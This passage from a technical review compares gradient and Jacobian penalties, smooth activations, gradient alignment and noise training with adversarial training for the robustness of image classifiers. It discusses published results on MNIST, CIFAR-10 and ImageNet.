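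Eleven people each looked at 30 altered images and named the two most plausible digits, or said that no digit was plausible.

| Network | MNIST: target judged most plausible | SVHN: target judged most plausible | MNIST: error judged reasonable | SVHN: error judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

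The differences all favour the penalty, but the evidence is weak. Comparing the rates of unreasonable errors in the ordinary and penalised networks gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. An error also counted as reasonable if the person found the image unrecognisable, though that is little evidence that the network's mistake made sense. The study included no adversarially trained network, so it cannot show that the effect is specific to gradient penalties. The penalised networks in this part also used a different penalty, on the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution.

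### Equal trade-offs at a very small budget

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly. They trained many copies of one six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the method and its strength:

- a penalty on the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient;
- training on a mixture of clean images and one-step $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks;
- training with seven-step PGD;
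- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on the differences between the class gradients.

The experiments measured each network's vulnerability by how often PGD attacks changed its predicted label. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. Each gradient penalty closely matched the one-step attack training it corresponds to in theory. Even PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the loss-gradient penalties. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse, when applied at high strengths.

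The choice of which gradient norm to penalize also made little difference. Across the trained networks, the gradient's average $\ell_1$ norm was proportional to its average $\ell_2$ norm, as expected if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. Penalizing either norm therefore reduced both and protected against both kinds of attack. Changing the attack altered the overall level of vulnerability but not its relation to the gradient norm.

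Some of these networks were trained only for accuracy and small gradients, without adversarial examples, and they became more robust. This is good evidence that small gradients cause robustness, at least against perturbations of the size tested, and it is stronger evidence than the correlation between gradient size and robustness in existing models.

That budget was 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose it to check the first-order approximation and wrote that they were not trying to recommend one defence over another.

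### Larger budgets on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman tested a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255 and 8/255. They compared their finite-difference penalty on the squared $\ell_1$ norm with seven-step adversarial training. They attacked each of 1,000 random test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives error rates.

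| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

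With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient penalty reduced the error at 2/255 from 70.82% to 18.47% in less than half the training time of either adversarial method.

Finlay and Oberman conclude that adversarial training is better by only about 5% at both budgets. At 8/255, the gap is about that size for the network adversarially trained at 2/255 (58.69% against 53.90%). The network trained at 8/255 is the natural comparison at that budget, and it beats the penalised network by 12.7 percentage points. At 2/255, the penalised network is 1.7 points behind one adversarially trained network and 4.4 points ahead of the other.

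The 12.7-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison either, because the network trained at 8/255 makes nearly twice as many errors on clean images. The network trained at 2/255 is a fairer comparison, and it has lower error than the penalised network with $\lambda = 1$ in all three error columns. The lead at 2/255 is small enough to be chance with 1,000 images, but the penalty's only advantage in the table is shorter training time.

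On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm and measured top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training | Clean top-5 error | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94% | 90.21% | 98.94% |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7.66% | 70.56% | 97.53% |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 10.26% | 52.79% | 95.93% |

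The stronger penalty helped a good deal at 2/255, but at 8/255 it left almost no robustness, even by this lenient measure. Adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken too long, so there is no baseline. (In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better ImageNet results from a gradient penalty with other network architectures.)

### How the budget reconciles the results

The equal trade-offs at 1.3/255 and the gap at 8/255 are compatible. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the perturbation size, while the effect of the gradient grows linearly, so curvature is about six times as important relative to the gradient at 8/255 as at 1.3/255. PGD training includes points well away from the image, so it can correct for curvature that a gradient penalty computed at the image misses.

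Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found signs of this even with tiny perturbations. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, with perturbations limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, the gradient at an image was on average only half as large as in its immediate surroundings. They suggest that this may be why PGD training works better in practice than one-step methods.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Finlay and Oberman did not try an $\ell_1$ penalty stronger than $\lambda = 1$, so we do not know how much of the gap at 8/255 a stronger one would have closed. Their $\ell_2$ experiments suggest that it might have closed some, but with a higher clean error. With $\lambda = 1$, the squared $\ell_2$ penalty raised the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest adversarial image from 0.12 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. The largest estimated error of the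 straight-line approximation within a distance of 1 was about the same for both networks, at 0.05 and 0.06. So a strong finite-difference penalty can flatten the loss some distance from the image. But the penalized network had a clean error of 20.31%, against 16.33% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was also at a disadvantage in the $\ell_2$ comparison, because it was trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

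### Penalising the Jacobian instead of the loss gradient

A loss-gradient penalty weakens as the network grows confident, and it acts mainly on the classes to which the network assigns substantial probability. A Jacobian penalty sums the squared gradients of all the scores with equal weight, so it stays strong on confidently classified images. It also needs no labels, but it has the drawback of flattening the scores of classes that are unlikely to be predicted.

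Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justify the penalty with a first-order estimate. If $M$ is the margin and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries of the Jacobian, the estimated $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest error is at least

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

This has the same form as the margin certificate, but it gives no guarantee because it uses only the slope at the image itself. Each network was first trained normally, and the penalty was added in a second phase. On MNIST, this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than applying the penalty from the start.

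The main test was DeepFool, an attack that treats the class boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ size of the successful perturbations on CIFAR-10, as a percentage of the image's $\ell_2$ norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 88.88% | 1.23% |
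| Loss-gradient penalty | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance without reducing clean accuracy, but the adversarial baseline is too weak to support the claim that the penalty generally beats adversarial training. That baseline increased the distance by less than 2%, whereas adversarial training in Finlay and Oberman's experiments increased the average $\ell_2$ distance more than fivefold. In one of Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST experiments, filling half of each training batch with adversarial images made the network easier to fool than a network trained with no defence. They did not test any network with PGD.

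Their ranking of the penalties also conflicts with that of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found the cross-Lipschitz penalty worse than penalties on the loss gradient. I would give more weight to the Simon-Gabriel comparison on which penalty gives the better trade-off, because it covers a range of strengths for every method, while the table above has one network per method.

The gap between the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties is surprising too, because they measure almost the same thing. With $K$ classes,

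$$\sum_{h,k}\|\nabla f_h - \nabla f_k\|_2^2 = 2K\,\|J\|_F^2 - 2\,\Big\|\sum_k \nabla f_k\Big\|_2^2$$

The last term measures changes that move all the scores together, which never affect the prediction. A network can eliminate it by subtracting the average score from every score, and the two penalties are then proportional. The difference in the table probably comes from the penalty strengths or the details of training. The identity also shows that the cross-Lipschitz penalty can be computed from only $K$ gradients, without the $K(K-1)/2$ separate norms that Jakubovitz and Giryes cite as a drawback.

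### Estimating the Jacobian with random projections

Even $K$ gradients per image are expensive when there are many classes. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida avoid computing them all. They draw a random unit vector $v$ with one entry per class and backpropagate the single number $v \cdot f(x)$. This gives the combination $v^\top J$ of the class gradients, and on average

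$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$$

Suppose there are two classes with gradients $(3,-4)$ and $(1,0)$, so the true value is $25 + 1 = 26$. The vector $v = (1,0)$ gives an estimate of $2 \times 25 = 50$, and $v = (0,1)$ gives $2 \times 1 = 2$. Over all directions, the estimates average 26.

For ten classes, the standard deviation of one estimate is at most about 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobians reduces this to about 12%. On MNIST, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as normal for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

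*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same projection to improve clean accuracy. In its experiments, the projection caused no loss of accuracy compared with the full calculation, and penalising the scores worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities.

In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm of a small CIFAR-10 network from 115 to 4.0, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. On MNIST, the penalty alone protected better than adversarial training against both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. But the adversarial training used one-step attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, while PGD could change it by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack,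 but adding it to adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks.

### Layer-by-layer penalties

A cheaper option is to penalise each layer's own Jacobian. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, uses

$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the input to neuron $i$'s activation function $\phi$, and $W_i^{(\ell)}$ contains that neuron's incoming weights. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. A forward pass supplies everything in the formula, so training needs no double backpropagation.

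A layer-wise penalty can penalize a network whose layers are steep individually but not in combination. Suppose one linear layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the squared norm of the full Jacobian is 2, but the layer-wise penalty is about 100. Hoffman and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, and cite earlier reports that layer-wise penalties reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness.

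Martnishn ran 960 experiments with small fully connected networks, covering six regularisation methods, four activation functions and eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, compared with 76.36% for an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% for no regularisation. Its leads over dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant. Martnishn did not test adversarial attacks, and the "noisy" version of MNIST had wrong labels rather than altered images. The results therefore concern ordinary accuracy and tolerance of bad data, and Martnishn warns against applying them to adversarial perturbations.

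### Distance from later CIFAR-10 results

Of these studies, only Finlay and Oberman's gives figures for CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best penalised network had a robust accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 54.0% for their best adversarially trained network. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and coworkers reached about 74% against AutoAttack by adversarially training a much larger network using synthetic images.

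The penalised network is thus at least 33 percentage points behind the 2024 result, and probably further, since Finlay and Oberman's attacks predate AutoAttack. Gradient penalties don't explain the whole gap, because Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network is also 20 points behind the 2024 result, which used far more computation and data.

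## Experiments on ImageNet and the role of smooth activation functions

Finlay and Oberman's best penalised ImageNet network, from 2019, had the correct label among its top five for only 47% of images under attacks of size 2/255. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a penalised network that ranked the correct label first for 66% of images under attacks of the same size. The main difference was in the network, as they used an old penalty, the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, minimised by double backpropagation.

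### The objective and the results

The training objective was

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$. ImageNet networks receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the perturbation budget in the network's own units. The penalty is therefore the first-order rise in loss under the best $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255. Its weight is 1.5 times that of the clean loss, so to first order the objective equals the loss under a one-step attack at 6/255. Training never actually used an attacked image.

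The network was a Swin-B that had already learned to classify ImageNet in the ordinary way. Starting from its weights cut training from 300 passes through the data to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight GPUs. For comparison, the same starting network went through adversarial training with three PGD steps, using what was then the best recipe for ImageNet. AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

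| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network kept 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255. The gap grew from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, as expected if the penalty controls the slope at the image but not the curvature around it. The two smaller gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the adversarial training was designed for 4/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, the gap stayed below ten points at every perturbation size up to 32/255, although any gap must shrink as both accuracies approach zero.

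Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked whether the penalised network only seemed robust because its gradients had become less useful to attacks. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by 0.02%, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08%. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, and about 54% when PGD used the penalised network's own gradients. If those gradients were misleading, the perturbations from the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more.

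A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 makes the penalty look better than it should, because the adversarial training baseline is weak. At 8/255, a penalised PreActResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 77.74% and a robust accuracy of 39.60%, against 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. The RobustBench list of Croce and colleagues includes an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 from 2020 with 79.84% clean and 43.93% robust accuracy, both higher than the penalised network's.

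### Training cost and the one-step alternative

On the same eight GPUs, one batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with three-step adversarial training. The penalty therefore took about 63% as long as adversarial training and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

One-step adversarial training should need less computation than the penalty or three-step PGD. Counting forward and backward passes separately, it takes four per batch, compared with five for the penalty and eight for three-step PGD. According to the first-order theory, it is also nearly the same method as the penalty. But after about 43 epochs, the network's robustness to stronger attacks collapsed, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. By epoch 57, it classified 52% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. One-step training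 measures the loss only at the end of a long step, so a network can lower its training loss by reducing the loss at that point and leaving it high elsewhere. The penalised network showed no such collapse in 100 epochs. Even just before the collapse, one-step training was 0.8 points behind the penalty under ten-step PGD.

### Replacing the ReLUs

Swin transformers use the GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the standard normal distribution function. Its graph resembles that of a ReLU with the corner rounded off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this smoothness was why the penalty worked so much better than before, and they tested the idea on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLUs.

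The experiments used three versions of a pretrained ResNet-50: the original with ReLUs, a copy with GELUs and a copy with SiLUs, another smooth function. Replacing the ReLUs reduced clean accuracy to zero, so all three versions were retrained for three passes through the data. Each version then went through 50 passes of either penalised or adversarial training. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

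| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for models trained with the gradient penalty and by one point for models trained adversarially. With smooth activations, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training on a 2015 architecture, so the Swin result does not depend on transformers.

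A single unit shows why the ReLU's corner matters. Suppose the unit receives $z = 2x + b$ and that $z = 0.1$ at some image. With a ReLU, the unit is on, so the slope of its output with respect to $x$ is 2. Lowering $b$ by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to zero. But the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero on both sides of the corner, so gradient descent on the slope would leave $b$ unchanged. With a GELU, the same change in $b$ reduces the slope from 1.16 to 0.84. The derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is 1.58 at the starting point, so gradient descent would lower $b$.

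In a ReLU network, then, the penalty's derivative can guide training to shrink the weights of active units but not to move the corners. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue from Taylor's theorem that gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to reduce it, because the gradient is not differentiable. The corners also make the penalty less informative, because a ReLU's slope can jump between the image and a point close to it. A GELU's slope changes by at most about 0.8 per unit of change in $z$, so a small gradient at the image is better evidence of how the network behaves at nearby points.

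At least for strong penalties, the ablation also counts against Etmann's view that the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient penalty are fairly harmless. It does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLUs, because it used only one penalty strength and one training recipe, and the ReLU network's low clean accuracy suggests that the penalty was too strong for it.

Optimisation difficulties may also explain some of the earlier disappointing results. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks crashed with a high initial learning rate or without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each network weight separately. They started the learning rate at $10^{-5}$ and gradually raised the weight on the gradient penalty over the first five passes through the training data.

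For adversarial training, later studies disagree about smooth activations. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, a 2025 comparison, found a robust accuracy of 50.67% with ReLU and only 37.54% with GELU under one learning-rate schedule. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), GELU was the best of the standard functions at 51.69%, but a tunable function with a maximum second derivative of 7 reached 54.79%. GELU's maximum is about 0.8, so the smoothest function was not the best in that study. Neither result involves a gradient penalty, so neither bears on the 23-point effect. They suggest, however, that the small gain from smoothness in adversarial training depends on the set-up.

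### What happens away from the image

The two robust Swin-B networks are almost equally smooth at the test images themselves. The average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both. The largest curvature in any direction averages 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about a million for the ordinary network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step towards their attacked versions and measured the loss, gradient and curvature along the way. All three grew faster in the penalised network than in the comparison network. The penalised network had the lower loss very close to the original image but the higher loss further out. This difference probably accounts for much of the remaining gap in robust accuracy.

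If so, penalising the gradient at other points should help. Ten more passes with the penalty applied to images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying the penalty to attacked images gave 56.49%, just above adversarial training alone. But that run lasted only one pass and started from the adversarially trained network, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

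The penalised network also has small gradients on many of the images it misclassifies without any attack, although flattening the loss there cannot raise robust accuracy. By contrast, the adversarially trained network has large gradients on nearly all the images where it makes such errors.

### Aligning gradients with image edges

Robust networks also have input gradients that trace the outlines of objects, whereas an ordinary network's input gradients resemble random noise. To measure this difference, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed an edge map for each image by squaring the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel and adding the squares. Across pixels, the correlation between the logarithms of edge strength and gradient size was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust ones.

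They then asked whether edge-like gradients cause robustness or only accompany it. They replaced the gradient penalty with a term that rewards high cosine similarity between the edge map and the gradient of one class's score. They drew the class at random at each step, favouring classes to which the network assigned high probability. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the term puts no explicit limit on the gradient's size. After 128 passes through the data, the network had a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robust accuracy is 62% of that achieved by adversarial training.

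Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but one of their failed attempts suggests a narrower explanation. They tried aligning the edge map with the saliency map, which is the largest absolute gradient value at each pixel. Training made the two maps match, but the network was not robust, because its gradients flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel even though their sizes followed the edges. Gradients that highlight edges are therefore not enough, and in the version that worked, the gradients were also smooth across the image.

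The successful version may also have limited the gradient's size indirectly. The edge map is the same whichever class is sampled, so training pulls the gradients of all likely classes in the same direction. Any part these gradients share moves all the scores together, so it cannot change the label.

### Other ways to align gradients

Researchers call gradients that people can interpret in this way perceptually aligned. Earlier work had found them in adversarially trained networks, and *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) showed that they also occur under randomized smoothing. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes them to robustness against changes that take an image away from the set of natural images. It also distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, which affect alignment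 and accuracy differently.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction on small images before the edge experiment. They trained networks so that each class's gradient pointed in a chosen direction. In the simplest version, the direction ran from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of that class. In the most elaborate, the direction came from a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. They attacked every network with AutoAttack, so their figures are as well tested as those for ImageNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 results.

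| Network and training | Clean | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial ($\ell_2$) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial ($\ell_\infty$) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
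| Vision transformer, adversarial ($\ell_2$) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial ($\ell_\infty$) | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

On the ResNet-18, alignment came close to adversarial training under $\ell_2$ but fell well short under $\ell_\infty$. It did much better than adversarial training on the vision transformer under $\ell_2$, and on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images. Adversarial training is known to struggle in these settings, so the advantage partly reflects a weak baseline. The aligned ResNet-18 was also more robust at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, with 30.43% accuracy against 18.81% for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, its accuracy was only 1.92%.

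The result for one arbitrary image per class is revealing because such a target has little to do with human perception. If $r$ is the chosen image, the target direction at image $x$ is $r - x$, which hardly changes when $x$ changes slightly. If a network's gradients matched this direction everywhere, they would turn slowly, and the network would have low curvature. Part of the benefit of alignment may therefore come from smoothness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the method brought only small gains on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

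A later alignment method shows how much the choice of attack matters. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the loss gradient with the image, and does the same for the features in the network's first few layers. Perturbations at right angles to the image then have no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can also use other directions, and the alignment does not limit the gradient's size.

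On CIFAR-10, their small network was 74.57% accurate under PGD, compared with 24.62% for adversarial training. Under a targeted attack of the kind AutoAttack includes, it was 19.35% accurate, compared with 28.04% for adversarial training. The accuracy of an edge-based version fell from 62.44% under PGD to 15.42% under the targeted attack. Drops this large suggest that PGD failed because of misleading gradients. The paper's AutoAttack test cannot have run properly, because it gave about 86% accuracy even for the undefended network, whose accuracy the targeted attack alone reduced to zero.

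Robust networks with image-like gradients also do not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust networks, including the penalised Swin-B, agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

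### Standing in 2026

The RobustBench team re-evaluated the released Swin-B and measured a robust accuracy of 51.56%, almost exactly the original figure. It also tested a larger penalised network, Swin-L. In the May 2026 list of Croce and colleagues, Swin-B ranks 15th and Swin-L ranks 13th among the ImageNet models at 4/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (MIMIR, ranked first) | Adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% |
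| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |

The gradient penalty trails by 4.6 points with Swin-B and 5.7 with Swin-L, so the larger network did not close the gap. Both penalised networks are still more robust than the average of 30 robust ImageNet models, which Bunzel (2026) calculated as 46.69% in *VanillaBench*. The leading entries in the list all date from 2023 and 2024.

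Reznik and colleagues measured 53.1% for the penalised Swin-B on 1,000 images, within sampling error of the other figures. On the same images, an adversarially trained vision transformer of similar size scored 49.7%, and an adversarially trained Swin-L scored 62.3%.

These later tests used the released weights, so they confirm the measurements but do not show that other groups can reproduce the training. The Swin-B and ResNet-50 experiments also started from pretrained networks, and a strong penalty might be harder to apply from scratch, since training crashed easily at the start. All the ImageNet attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which is the kind an $\ell_1$ penalty is designed for.

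## Experiments with noise training and random corruption

In theory, noise training should make a network much more accurate on noisy inputs but only somewhat harder to attack. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks on noisy images and comparing them with the ordinary and adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. On ImageNet, they compared an ordinary Inception v3, a convolutional network, with versions trained on noise. They found no public ImageNet network robust enough to represent adversarial training in the comparison.

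The training code drew a new noise level for each image, uniformly between 0 and an upper limit, so training "at $\sigma = 0.4$" used noise levels between 0 and 0.4.

### Measured distances to the nearest error

To test the half-space model, Ford and colleagues found, for each image, the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be $2.33\sigma$ away. They searched for the nearest error using PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction, on both datasets and for both ordinary and noise-trained networks.

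For a single image, the nearest error can be much closer than the formula predicts. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ received a particular wrong label. From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack targeting the label found one at 0.189, but a PGD attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula describes only the part of the boundary shared with one wrong class, and another class may be much closer.

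Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, with noise training having the larger effect on the first and adversarial training on the second. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the half-space prediction, as its nearest error was further away than its accuracy in noise would suggest. Under PGD with 100 steps, noise training moderately improved robust accuracy, and adversarial training improved it more.

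Ford and colleagues also measured the distances from the noisy copies to errors, using 1,000 copies per image and 200 PGD steps. For all five networks, these distances were close to the limit set by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors further from the noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It resists small $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as black or white. A threshold at 0.5 would remove any change of up to 0.3 to a pure black pixel, but Gaussian noise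 with $\sigma = 0.3$ would push about 5% of black pixels over it. The boundary is then far from flat, and resistance to small attacks is weak evidence of accuracy in noise.

### Corruptions other than noise

Results on ImageNet-C show how far the benefit of noise training extends. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on images corrupted in memory, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training ($\sigma = 0.4$) |
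|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Overall | 45.0% | 52.6% |

The overall figure leaves out Gaussian noise, because the network trained on it, and three corruptions that Ford and colleagues could not run. But it still includes shot noise and impulse noise, which are similar to Gaussian noise. Without those two, the average over the remaining nine corruptions rises from 46.4% to 49.4%, a gain of 3.0 percentage points instead of 7.6.

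On CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary network had an average accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 80.9% for the adversarially trained network and 81.2% for a network trained on noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$. Raising the maximum $\sigma$ to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network. Adversarial training did better than noise training on every kind of blur but worse on every kind of noise.

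Adversarial training and noise training both lowered accuracy on low-contrast images. At the most severe setting, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the one trained on noise up to 0.1 19.4%. The ranking was the same in severe fog. This is probably because low contrast shrinks the differences between pixel values, and both kinds of training make a network less sensitive to small differences.

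Even the gain on noise was fragile. The public version of ImageNet-C stores its images as JPEG files, and the compression slightly changes the structure of the noise, in a way that people can hardly see. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on images corrupted in memory and 10% accurate on the compressed ones. Averaged over all severities, its advantage on Gaussian noise fell from 27.2 points to 3.7. Most of the robustness it had learned was specific to independent Gaussian noise.

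### Choosing the noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results than Ford and colleagues on the public ImageNet-C benchmark with tuned noise. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, tried nine noise levels and left half of each training batch clean. A single fixed level worked best. It matched or beat almost all earlier methods for ResNet-50, including far more elaborate ones. The architecture, starting point and noise schedule all differed between the two studies, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

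They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, which they trained to make the noise as harmful as possible. This generator produced noise independently for each pixel and at a fixed $\ell_2$ length, so it could change the distribution of the noise but not target particular features of an image. They trained the two networks in alternation. Accuracy rose further, including on corruptions unrelated to noise. Letting the generator correlate noise across neighbouring pixels improved accuracy on images corrupted with snow, which the noise patterns resembled.

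Under adversarial attacks, the network trained this way was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained ImageNet network from another group also did slightly worse than an ordinary one on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and much worse on several other corruptions. Adversarial training's overall gain on CIFAR-10-C therefore does not carry over reliably to larger images.

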